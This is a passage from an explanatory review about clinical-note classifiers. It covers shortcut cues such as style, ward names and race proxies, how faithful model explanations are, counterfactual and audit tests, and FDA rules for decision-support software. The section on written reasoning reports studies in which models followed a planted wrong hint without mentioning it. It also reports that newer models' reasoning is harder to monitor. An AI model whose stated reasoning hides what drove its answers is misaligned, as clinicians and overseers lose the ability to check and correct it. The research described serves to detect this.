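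Balancing the training data is the right remedy here, because deleting or standardizing the unusual words would remove the information the classifier needs. But researchers have to know which groups to balance, and Pedersen and colleagues had too few examples of clots in the liver, brain and arms to train on them.

Notes also reveal a patient's race through a mix of illness, care and the author's attitude. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, removed explicit references to race from nursing notes about some 58,000 Black and White patients in Boston and New York. Models could still tell the two groups apart, with an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Forty-two physicians who read a sample of the Boston notes did barely better than guessing, identifying the patient's race correctly 54% of the time.

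Some of the words that predicted a patient's race were diseases more common in Black patients, such as sickle cell anemia. Others reflected the nurse writing the note. Nurses more often described Black patients as "very difficult", and they mentioned husbands less often for married Black women than for married White women. "Bruising" and "reddened" predicted that a patient was White, which may mean that nurses were missing these signs on darker skin. If so, even accurate mentions of bruising depend partly on what the nurse noticed.

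Deleting predictive words doesn't separate writing style from clinical content. After Adam and colleagues removed the 25 words most predictive of each race, race could still be predicted from the Boston notes with an AUROC of 0.73, and the deleted words included diagnoses and symptoms.

To test whether a model would use these clues, the researchers randomly assigned an invented condition to half of 4,028 patients, equally often in both races, and simulated doctors who treated it less often in Black patients. A model trained on those decisions repeated part of the bias without being given anyone's race. When the simulated doctors treated eligible Black patients 10 percentage points less often, the model recommended treatment for them about 3 points less often. When the gap in the doctors' decisions was 30 points, the gap in the model's recommendations was nearly 10 points.

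The overlap may be smaller in more technical documents. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* found that a model that identified a cancer's location from pathology reports shared few features with one that predicted race. Removing the shared features changed the F1 score for the three largest racial groups by at most 1.1 points. Pathology reports describe tissue, so pathologists have less reason to mention a patient's character or family.

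### Tone and typing errors in patients' messages

Patients' own messages vary even more in style than doctors' notes. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered messages from cancer patients and posts from a medical forum, then asked four models, including GPT-4, for advice. They recorded whether the advice was to manage the problem at home, see a clinician or have a test. Models can give different answers to the same question, so the researchers subtracted the changes that occurred when they repeated the original message.

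The table shows the remaining changes, in percentage points, for advice on managing at home. The last column covers patients for whom the models, after the alteration, wrongly recommended staying at home.

| Alteration | Advice changed | Wrongly told to stay home |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 2.3 |
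| Colorful tone | 12.9 | 5.9 |

The results for spaces and lowercase letters are the most convincing, because a simple program made those changes without changing the words. The results for tone are harder to interpret. A language model made messages "colorful" by adding exclamations and words such as "really" and "very", but "very tired" is a different symptom from "tired". An uncertain tone can also change the clinical content, because "I think I had a fever" is weaker evidence than "I had a fever".

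Comparing models with human readers helps identify such changes in meaning. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 36 medical students on the same three questions. It found that changes of gender and style affected the models' decisions more than the students'. But the students were more affected when a language model had turned a case into a conversation or a summary, so human judgment isn't a neutral standard either.

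*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) counted only cases in which most physicians gave the same recommendation before and after the change. GPT-4o's baseline accuracy was 91.7%, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%, but it fell by 10.1 percentage points when the tone was colorful. Keeping only those cases is a good way to exclude changes in meaning, but it also makes the physicians look more consistent than they are.

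Newer models seem much less sensitive to writing style, at least when diagnosing from a complete history. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (Xia, 2026) used six versions of each of 400 real cases from a Shanghai hospital: neutral, very polite, poorly educated, anxious, dialectal and medically well informed. Every version had to keep the same onset, trigger, symptoms and important negative findings. In Chinese, accuracy across the six styles ranged from 97.9% to 99.1% for GPT-6.2 Astra, from 97.5% to 98.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, and from 96.7% to 97.8% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

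Xia also compared the models' full answers. Changing the style altered them only slightly more than repeating the same question did. However, the "semantic similarity" score actually measured overlap in words or pairs of characters, so it could miss a small but important change such as "urgent" to "not urgent".

Better models may not be the only reason for this stability. Style also made no significant difference to the accuracy of three weaker models in the same study, although their answers varied so much between repetitions that a small effect would have been hard to see. The task may explain part of the contrast with the 2025 triage test. The cases covered 35 common conditions, and diagnosing a common disease from a full history leaves less room for doubt than deciding whether an anxious patient can stay at home. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 test on these newer models.

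Medical training doesn't reliably make models less sensitive to wording. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) found that specialized medical models were sometimes more stable than general ones when the wording changed and sometimes less.

### When drinking is evidence of drug use

Associated facts pose a different problem from tone, because the association may be true. Sakib and colleagues (2025) found that a Llama model often reported drug use when a social history recorded only drinking, and they tried several remedies. The table gives the share of notes without recorded drug use in which each model wrongly reported it.

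| Model and remedy | Notes that record drinking | Notes that do not | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, instruction only | 66.2% | 28.8% | 37.4 |
| Three worked examples | 48.3% | 11.7% | 36.6 |
| Up to eight examples | 45.5% | 10.8% | 34.7 |
| Warning not to infer one behavior from another | 40.7% | 5.4% | 35.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 33.8% | 6.8% | 27.0 |
| Llama 8B, before fine-tuning | 73.1% | 37.4% | 35.7 |
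| Llama 8B, after fine-tuning | 32.4% | 12.2% | 20.2 |

Every remedy reduced the errors, but the first three left the gap between the two groups almost unchanged. With the warning, the model was 7.5 times as likely to make the error when a note recorded drinking, up from 2.3 times originally. The warning apparently made the model more reluctant to report drug use in general without much weakening the influence of alcohol. Step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning narrowed the gap. The study's main measure counts only false alarms, so a model that always answered "none" would get a perfect score. A hospital would also need to know how many real cases the model missed with each remedy.

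Drinking can be a legitimate risk factor for drug use when the purpose is to decide which patients to ask about drugs. Suppose that 20% of drinkers and 5% of other patients in a clinic use drugs. A nurse could fairly start by asking the drinkers, and a model that ignored drinking would be less useful for that purpose.

The extraction task is to identify what the note records, not to estimate how likely the patient is to use drugs. If the note reads "Drinks socially. Denies illicit drug use", the answer is "none", however common drug use is among drinkers. If the note doesn't mention drugs, the answer is "unknown", even if there is a 20% chance that the patient uses them.

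The model's answer would usually be wrong even as a guess about the patient. A 20% chance of drug use means odds of 1 to 4. If a written denial is nine times as common among non-users as among users, it lowers the odds to 1 to 36, or just under 3%. A fair use of the association would therefore favor "no" both for a drinker who denies using drugs and for one whose note doesn't mention them.

Background knowledge helps a reader understand a clinical note. For example, a reader knows that "quit" in "Tobacco: quit 2010" refers to smoking. But using such knowledge to add a fact the author left out, such as inferring "current drug use" from drinking, is risky because later users will take the entry for something a clinician observed. A risk model that receives both the drinking and the inferred drug use will then count the same evidence twice.

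The same reasoning applies to sex. Among patients whose notes recorded drinking, the Llama model with the instruction alone wrongly reported drug use for 71% of men and 54% of women. Even if men in that population did use drugs more often, that wouldn't justify adding drug use to a man's record.

### An experiment to tell signal from noise

For prediction, the first step is to compare notes by the same author. In the invented example, ranking all patients by brevity alone gives an AUROC of 0.61 in both rows of the table. Within each doctor's own patients, the AUROC is 0.50 if style is habit and 0.61 if style reflects illness. Researchers should also compare patients with similar vital signs and test results on equally busy shifts. If brevity no longer predicts death in these comparisons, it only repeats what the rest of the record shows or reflects the doctor's workload, and removing it should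 have little effect on how well the model predicts death.

Existing records can't settle the question if doctors' patients differ in ways that nobody recorded. A hospital could address this by randomly assigning new patients among equally qualified doctors, where that is safe. Sicker patients would then no longer tend to go to particular doctors, so any remaining link between style and death within a doctor's notes would have to come from how that doctor writes about different patients.

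Templates need a separate trial in which the software picks at random between two suitable templates for some patients, and doctors choose as usual for the rest. If a template predicts death only when doctors choose it, the information comes from their choice rather than the template's wording. The template would then be a record of the clinician's own judgment, like a palliative-care referral.

The next step is a counterfactual test like the one for hospital headings, but with each note rewritten in several styles. It should use Xia's comparison with repeated runs, and clinicians who don't know the purpose should confirm that the versions describe equally sick patients. Synthetic notes can provide an additional control. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) generates a patient's history, then gives each staff member a random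 writing style, such as concise, narrative or bullet points. Style in those notes can't reflect illness, so a model that changes its prediction with the style is making an error. But because the styles are random, the notes can't show how real doctors write when a patient is deteriorating.

Researchers can test a method for removing style by training one model on the original notes and another on notes with the style deleted, rewritten or balanced. If the second model has a lower AUROC across all patients but the same AUROC within each author's patients, the method has probably removed a cue to the author. If its AUROC is lower within each author's patients, the method has probably removed clinical information too. Even then, the lost information may not be worth restoring for use at another hospital, where style may relate to illness differently. Doctors there might, for example, write longer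 notes about their sickest patients.

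## Whether explanations show what a model used

Rewriting notes in several styles and randomizing templates takes a lot of work, so a hospital may look at the model's explanations instead. Methods that use knowledge bases or feature constraints also rely on explanations. A doctor who checks a path through a knowledge graph assumes that the model used it, and a researcher has to find a shortcut before suppressing it.

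An explanation is plausible if a doctor finds it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what produced the prediction. For the woman in the invented discharge note, "creatinine has doubled" is a plausible reason for a high risk score, but it is unfaithful if the model would have given the same score to anyone on Ward 7 West.

### Attention weights and word scores

Attention is the step in which a language model combines information from different words. The model gives each word i a weight aᵢ and calculates Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where the weights add up to 1 and vᵢ is a list of numbers representing the word. Researchers often displayed these weights as a heat map over the text, as if they showed which words mattered.

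*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights show which words a model relied on, using text classifiers, some trained on MIMIC notes. The weights often disagreed with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights could often produce nearly the same prediction. This can happen whenever several words have similar vectors, because the classifier uses a weighted sum of those vectors. Modern encoders add a further problem by applying attention many times. By the later layers, the vector for "creatinine" also contains information from the rest of the note, possibly including the hospital's name.

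Word attribution is tied more closely to the prediction. SHAP, the method Cho and colleagues used to find discharge words, adds the words of a note one at a time, measures how much each one changes the prediction, and averages over the possible orders. Integrated gradients starts from a blank input x′ and moves in small steps to the real input x, adding up the model's sensitivity to each input i along the way:

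φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Here f is the model's output, t runs from 0 (blank) to 1 (the real note), and the scores φᵢ add up to the difference between the two predictions.

SHAP scores and deletion tests can give different results when two cues carry the same information. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk if a note contains the hospital name "Mercy" or the name of one of its wards, "Ward 7 West", and 10% if it contains neither. In a note with both, whichever cue SHAP adds first raises the predicted risk by 20 points and the other adds nothing. SHAP averages over the two orders, so each cue gets a score of 10 points. Deleting either cue leaves the prediction at 30%, because the other is still there. Both results are correct, but someone who saw only the deletion test might conclude that the model ignores the hospital.

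A score also doesn't show what the model has learned about a word. "Discharge" can mean release from the hospital or fluid from a wound, and its SHAP score doesn't show which meaning affected the prediction.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that nobody already suspects. They trained image models to rely on planted cues, such as a hospital tag or a blurred background, and then examined the explanations. The explanation methods they tested were of little use to someone who didn't already know which cue to look for, especially when the cue, like blur, had no outline to highlight. Explanations for clinical notes may have the same problem, because a cue such as brevity isn't located in any particular word.

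### Written reasoning

A language model can also write out its reasoning. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that this reasoning can be complete and correct even if it did not cause the answer. Grading it therefore can't establish that it is faithful to how the model reached the answer. To test that, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes.

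In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 relied on the information in their stated reasoning when answering 100 medical exam questions. For each reasoning step, they removed the matching part of the question and asked the model again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six other models and 150 questions. Each model listed the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one at a time. On average, 23% of the removals changed the answer. Bolla and colleagues conclude that models often cite concepts that did not drive their answers.

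Low percentages like these don't prove that the reasoning was unfaithful. A doctor's real reasons for diagnosing heart failure might be breathlessness, swollen legs and an ultrasound scan, even if she would keep the diagnosis with any one of them missing.

The 23% may also be too high, because answers can change for other reasons. Bolla and colleagues separately reworded the questions while trying to keep every clinical detail. The table compares the two kinds of change.

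| Model | Accuracy | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7 | 72% | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 82% | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma | 87% | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM | 55% | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, removing a concept the model had cited as a reason changed the answer no more often than rewording the question did. The test seems to have detected a real effect of the cited concepts mainly in DeepSeek-R1, MedGemma and, less clearly, GPT-4o-mini. In the paper's worked example, one cited concept was DiGeorge syndrome, a diagnosis the model had inferred. The case as printed never mentions the syndrome, yet the paper counts its removal as having changed the answer.

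The same instability could explain why removals changed 21% of correct answers but 40% of incorrect ones. A model that is unsure of an answer is more likely to be wrong and more likely to give a different answer after any edit. Bolla and colleagues suggest instead that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But their data fit the instability explanation, since removals had more effect on questions where a model's answers varied between repeated runs.

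Adding a known cause gives clearer evidence than removing a claimed one. Afolabi and colleagues added a hint to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, although they had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without the hint. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, and ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. The researchers' automated search may have missed subtle mentions, but that could not explain such a large gap. In a hospital, the equivalent might be a referral letter that names the wrong diagnosis.

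Written reasoning has not become a better guide in models newer than these. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) found that asking for reasoning also lowered accuracy on clinical text, most of all in weaker models.

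### Labeled internal features

With sparse autoencoders, researchers extract features directly from a model's internal activity instead of asking the model about itself. The explanation can still be wrong if the autoencoder finds the wrong features, if someone labels them badly, or if a correct label doesn't describe the feature's effect.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the first possibility on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, some features were common and most were rare. TopK autoencoders, the type behind CAST's best results, recovered 43% of the features. Three other types, including the Matryoshka autoencoders that CAST also used, recovered only 7% to 9%. All four reconstructed the data about equally well, so good reconstruction did not mean that they had found the right features.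 They mostly found the common ones, so they would probably miss a ward name or an unusual template.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on how well automated labels fit their features, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones. On editing the model's knowledge, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. A high score for readable labels is therefore weak evidence that training found anything meaningful. Trained features may still be useful, since blocking artifact features and blocking mortality features had opposite effects in CAST.

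Retraining an autoencoder can also change its features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained with different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that a feature can look clear in the passages that activate it most, yet fail to activate when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning. In TopK autoencoders, this happened mainly with rare features. A filter that suppresses the feature for a heading might therefore miss the same heading when another doctor words it differently.

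Labels usually describe when a feature activates, which can differ from what it does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) give an example from a Llama model, though it involves a single neuron rather than an autoencoder feature. The neuron pushes the model toward the word "John", both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, but the automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. More encouragingly, they found that overall, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

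Clinicians have now checked some medical feature labels, but not those from CAST, which labeled a general "worsening symptoms" feature as lung disease. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained autoencoders for a system that retrieves medical passages in response to questions. Five medical experts read a feature's label and a passage, then judged whether the passage would activate the feature. Their averaged judgments were right for 27 of 30 passages, and all three errors were missed activations.

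The labels in that test were among the best, because the researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest automated scores. The task was also fairly easy, since each feature was either strongly active or inactive. When a language model used the labels to predict activation across a wider range of features, its predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with actual activation on the collection used for training, and 0.23 to 0.33 on five others. These correlations may be low partly because the predicting model had only 4 billion parameters. Still, a label written for one set of documents may not fit a hospital's own documents.

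Unlike CAST, the retrieval system lets anyone calculate exactly how much each feature contributed to a passage's rank, because it ranks passages by comparing their features with those of the question. For a question about monitoring newborns on retinoid drugs, it ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and one containing the answer twenty-third. The acne passage scored higher on "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance", which outweighed its score of zero on "infant health". That explanation is faithful by construction, provided the labels are right, but they aren't always. For example, a feature labeled "pandemic impact" helped match a passage to a question about kidney stones and quality of life.

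The research groups that developed many of these methods have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now prioritizes safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

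In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the description. The descriptions became more informative during training, and they helped Anthropic audit a model before release. But training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than faithful wording, so the researchers checked their audit findings with independent methods.

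### Altered notes

Counterfactual tests don't require explanations of a model's predictions, and they work on a vendor's model even if the hospital can't inspect its internals. Van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, changed the age, gender or ethnicity in patients' notes and recorded how the predictions of three clinical encoders changed. The models behaved very differently even after fine-tuning on the same data, and those with the best test scores had not always learned the most medically plausible patterns.

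A good test specifies which features should affect the prediction as well as which shouldn't. For example, the predicted risk of death should generally rise with age, so a model whose predictions didn't change with age would be as suspect as one whose predictions changed with the ward's name.

These tests miss any cue that nobody chose to change, and they can give false reassurance when they change one cue at a time. A model that responds to either "Mercy" or "Ward 7 West" would pass if a test replaced the hospital's name or the ward alone, and fail only if it replaced both. Some edits also produce impossible patients, such as a man with a history of pregnancy, and a strange prediction for such a note is weak evidence of how the model handles real notes.

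### Auditing the data and varying what a model encodes

Researchers can start with the dataset when deciding which cues to change. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, which applies the two measures from Data AUDIT to text and tables as well as images. The measures are utility (an attribute's association with the label) and detectability. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut.

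One task was to recognize stigmatizing language about patients in 5,201 passages from medical records. For two of the three types of language, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex, so a team that checked only race and sex would have missed the stronger cue. In images of skin lesions, the year and the dimensions of the original image ranked highest, probably because they reveal which clinic or camera the picture came from.

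G-AUDIT measures whether a model could use an attribute, not whether it does, and it doesn't distinguish shortcuts from valid features. In data on intensive-care patients, ventilator use and a missing temperature reading were both highly detectable. A ventilator is a sign of severe illness, whereas a missing temperature may only reflect how staff keep records. Someone with clinical knowledge has to judge which features are valid. The audit also covers only recorded attributes, so it can't flag a template whose name is not in the data.

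In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained 125 versions of a chest X-ray model that detects fluid around the lungs. Each version had a second output that predicted the patient's age, and they varied how strongly training encouraged or discouraged the encoding of age in the layers shared by both outputs. They then checked whether versions that encoded more age information also had more unequal error rates across ages.

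The correlation was weak in the original data (magnitude 0.22), strong when the researchers made age more predictive of the disease (0.67), and not significant when they balanced the ages. Among versions that encoded age about equally well, performance varied by 1.6% per decade of age with balanced data but by 47% with biased data. These results are unusually clear evidence that a model can encode an attribute without using it as a shortcut.

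The test is less decisive near the threshold. In a skin-disease model that was much worse at recognizing acne in older patients, the correlation had a magnitude of 0.18 and was not quite significant, and Brown and colleagues concluded that shortcut learning did not seem to be the cause. But that is close to the 0.22 they treated as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data. The method also requires training dozens of versions of a model, so it tests a way of building models and gives less evidence about the particular model a hospital has bought. It should also work on clinical notes, with the hospital of origin in place of age, although Brown and colleagues tested only images.

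### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

In another image experiment, a model could classify the training data equally well by detecting the disease or a sign of its treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on an X-ray. A model that relies on the tube will find patients already being treated and miss those who still need treatment.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 1,152 X-rays. Half showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and half showed neither. They tested it on 100 other patients, 25 for each combination of collapsed lung (present or absent) and drain (present or absent). Accuracy in the worst of the four groups was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% when the same classifier was trained on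 balanced data.

They then added a penalty to the ordinary training loss R:

L = R + λ E[⟨∇s(z), v⟩²]

z is the model's internal activity for an image, s is its score for a collapsed lung, and v is the direction in which the activity differs between images with and without a drain. E is the average over images, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty resembles Ross and colleagues' but applies to a concept inside the model instead of to a marked input, so it could be more practical for text.

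Penalizing a direction based on drain labels closed most of the gap to balanced training. Fel and colleagues also tried to find the shortcut without naming it beforehand. They used a language model to flag sparse autoencoder features that did not look like evidence of a collapsed lung, including features for drains, heart-monitor leads and text in the image margins. Penalizing several directions built from these features matched or exceeded balanced training in some versions.

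The search relied partly on drain labels. The researchers used them to balance the images from which they calculated the directions, and chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on patients whose drain status they knew. The result is also imprecise. With 25 patients in a group, an accuracy of 56% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 37% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. The penalty made the model less dependent on drains, but the model was still not good at recognizing a collapsed lung in at least one group.

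In other experiments, Fel and colleagues also found that a penalized concept can persist in a form that the original detector misses. The concept may therefore remain even if the detector stops working after training.

### Evidence that a model does not use a feature

No single test can justify the claim that a model doesn't use a feature, but several together can support a narrow version of it. If a classifier is suspected of recognizing which hospital a note came from, reviewers would first check the training notes for every recorded attribute linked to the hospital, such as wards, templates and authors. Attribution scores and feature labels can add candidates that nobody recorded. When explanations are used only to find candidates, an unfaithful one wastes some time but doesn't produce false reassurance.

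The main evidence should come from the finished model. Researchers would swap all the hospital's known cues, both together and one at a time, and make control edits of the same size. They should check the change in predicted risk for each note, because increases for some patients and decreases for others can average to zero. If none of 300 randomly chosen notes changes by more than one percentage point, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar notes would, whereas the same result with 30 notes would only show that fewer than about 10% would.

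They should then reverse the link between hospital and outcome in the test set, as Tan and colleagues did, to catch cues that the edits missed. If performance holds up both overall and within each hospital, and the edits had no effect, the model is unlikely to be relying on the hospital of origin.

Researchers also need a positive control to check that their tests can detect a shortcut. They can train a second model on data in which the hospital strongly predicts the outcome, confirm that this model uses the hospital, and run the same tests on it. If the tests miss the shortcut, then finding no shortcut in the real model is only weak evidence that it has none.

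If researchers can access the model's internal activity, they should also train new detectors, including flexible ones, to identify the hospital from it, instead of reusing the detector from training. If a new detector succeeds, they can alter the hospital information inside the model and see whether the predictions change. If every detector fails, the hospital probably has little influence on the predictions, though a better detector might still identify it.

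These tests would justify claiming only that changing the hospital's known cues shifts this version's predictions by no more than a stated amount on notes like those tested. A new template or a software update would require new tests.

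## What regulators accept as sufficient evidence

Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom generally don't require developers to show which features a classifier uses. They want evidence that it performs safely for its intended use, meaning the purpose, users and patients that the manufacturer specifies. The main exception applies to software in the United States that the regulator does not review.

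### When software that reads notes is a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document revised in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. It is not binding, but it shows what the agency intends to enforce. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

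1. It does not analyze medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

A classifier that reads discharge summaries and estimates each patient's risk of dying meets the first criterion if it reads only text. It would fail if it also analyzed hourly heart rate and oxygen readings from the record, because the FDA counts those as a pattern.

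Discharge summaries are on the FDA's list of medical information, so the classifier seems to meet the second criterion too. The FDA also says the information's relevance to patient care must be supported by "well-understood and accepted sources", which is close to the relevance condition for a valid feature. In one FDA example, software predicts heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would not enforce device rules against this software, but would if it also used genetic variants with no established relevance.

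By that logic, a developer would struggle to justify using the ward's name as a separate input. But the guidance does not discuss irrelevant text inside an accepted document, so "Ward 7 West" could reach the model as part of a discharge summary without anyone having to justify it.

The third criterion is harder for a classifier to meet, because the FDA treats a specific diagnostic or treatment output as a directive. But it does not intend to enforce the rules if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that uses a patient's characteristics and published evidence to estimate the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. The FDA would regulate the software if it instead predicted death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate action.

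An estimate of 90-day risk used to plan follow-up care might avoid FDA review, although a language model trained on old notes is not the same as published evidence. An alert that tells staff to act now would need FDA review.

### The test of independent review

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the software's purpose, users and inputs, and explain in plain language how they built and tested it. They should describe the data, including which sites it came from, so that a clinician can judge whether it represents her patients. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient and flag missing data.

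Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion however much it discloses. FDA officials Faruq and Deoras explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) that people rely too heavily on automated advice when they have no time to consider other information, which is why the software that predicts death in hospital fails. The agency has not defined "time-critical", as the law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Predicting a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours counts as urgent, but predicting death within 90 days after a transplant apparently does not. A 30-day prediction made at discharge falls between the two, and whether it counts as urgent may depend on how staff are supposed to use it.

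The FDA's closest example to a note classifier is software that reads a patient's record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and stated its purpose, users and overall performance. The agency would still regulate it as a device, for three reasons:

- The developer does not adequately disclose which information the software takes from the record or the report.
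- Clinicians can't see how many cases came from each site, or other details they would need to judge whether the results apply to their patients.
- They also can't see which key variables influenced a recommendation.

A developer who wants the exemption has to show clinicians which features mattered, but the guidance doesn't call for proof that the displayed features are the ones the model used. A list of influential words could formally satisfy the recommendation even if it left out a shortcut the model used.

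According to *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the FDA document by the consultancy Innolitics, the FDA's suggestions for showing how the software reached its advice include matching a patient's data to a guideline's criteria and comparing the patient with a reference database. These methods suit a rule-based program much better than a language model. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test whether users understand the basis of a recommendation. Such a test would not necessarily show whether clinicians can use that basis.

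A developer who can't explain a model may therefore still sell it by submitting it for review and showing that it works. This arrangement makes some sense because either the clinician can check each recommendation or the agency checks the product. However, neither route requires the developer to show that the model doesn't rely on a particular shortcut.

### What the FDA asks of a regulated device

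A developer usually seeks clearance by showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New types of device with low or moderate risk have a separate route, called De Novo, and the riskiest devices need full approval. In each case, regulators mainly assess whether the device is safe and effective for its intended use.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on what to include in marketing submissions for AI-enabled devices and how to manage those devices throughout their life. In it, the FDA asks developers to describe their training and test data, keep the two independent, and report performance in relevant groups of patients. These steps would help reveal whether a classifier relies on hospital-specific cues if the test data came from hospitals not represented in the training data and the developer reported each hospital's results separately.

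The document was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalizing it a top priority for the fiscal year that had just begun (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The FDA had listed it as a lower priority the year before.

Guidance on planned changes is further along. In a predetermined change control plan, a developer describes the changes it plans to make to a model and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The developer can then make the covered changes without a new application. The FDA first finalized this guidance in December 2024, according to RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory specialists. It issued another final version in August 2025, which Brown and Szewczyk (2025) summarize in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

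An obvious use of such a plan would be to retrain a note classifier on each hospital's own notes. But if the plan required only a test on later notes from the same hospital, a model that had learned to rely on ward names could pass and go into use without further review. A safer plan would also require a test on notes in which the link between ward and outcome is reversed.

### Generative models and authorized devices

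The FDA is also considering how to regulate generative AI, including general language models that answer prompts. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until October 19. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not change any policy.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) compares assessing a device with assessing a doctor, who takes exams and then works under supervision. It lists ten abilities that developers might test, including safe escalation, clinical knowledge and calibrated uncertainty. Testing robustness would involve repeating a question, rewording it and changing the order of the inputs. Another test would compare performance across groups defined by characteristics such as dialect and literacy.

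After these tests, a developer might confirm the results using past patients' data, a silent trial, actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases, or a prospective study. The tests would apply to the finished product, not just the underlying language model.

If the FDA adopted these ideas, the rewording tests and silent running would address shortcuts based on style and timing better than its current guidance does. None of the ten elements specifically addresses whether a model recognizes which hospital a note came from. The FDA is also asking whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would help with hospital-based shortcuts only if the monitoring reported results by hospital.

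It is unclear how much of this would apply to a fine-tuned encoder, which outputs a score, not text. A general-purpose model that answers "Yes" or "No" to a question about a clinical note seems more likely to count as generative.

No authorized device appears to classify hospital notes with a language model, so there is no published FDA evidence for one. In September 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none enabled by generative AI. That leaves open whether any use encoders. The statement also seems inconsistent with Innolitics' account of UpDoc, a product cleared in December 2025 with a narrow language-model function that clinicians supervise. The two sources may define generative AI devices differently, since Innolitics describes UpDoc as conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol. UpDoc follows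 up with patients between visits and does not classify notes.

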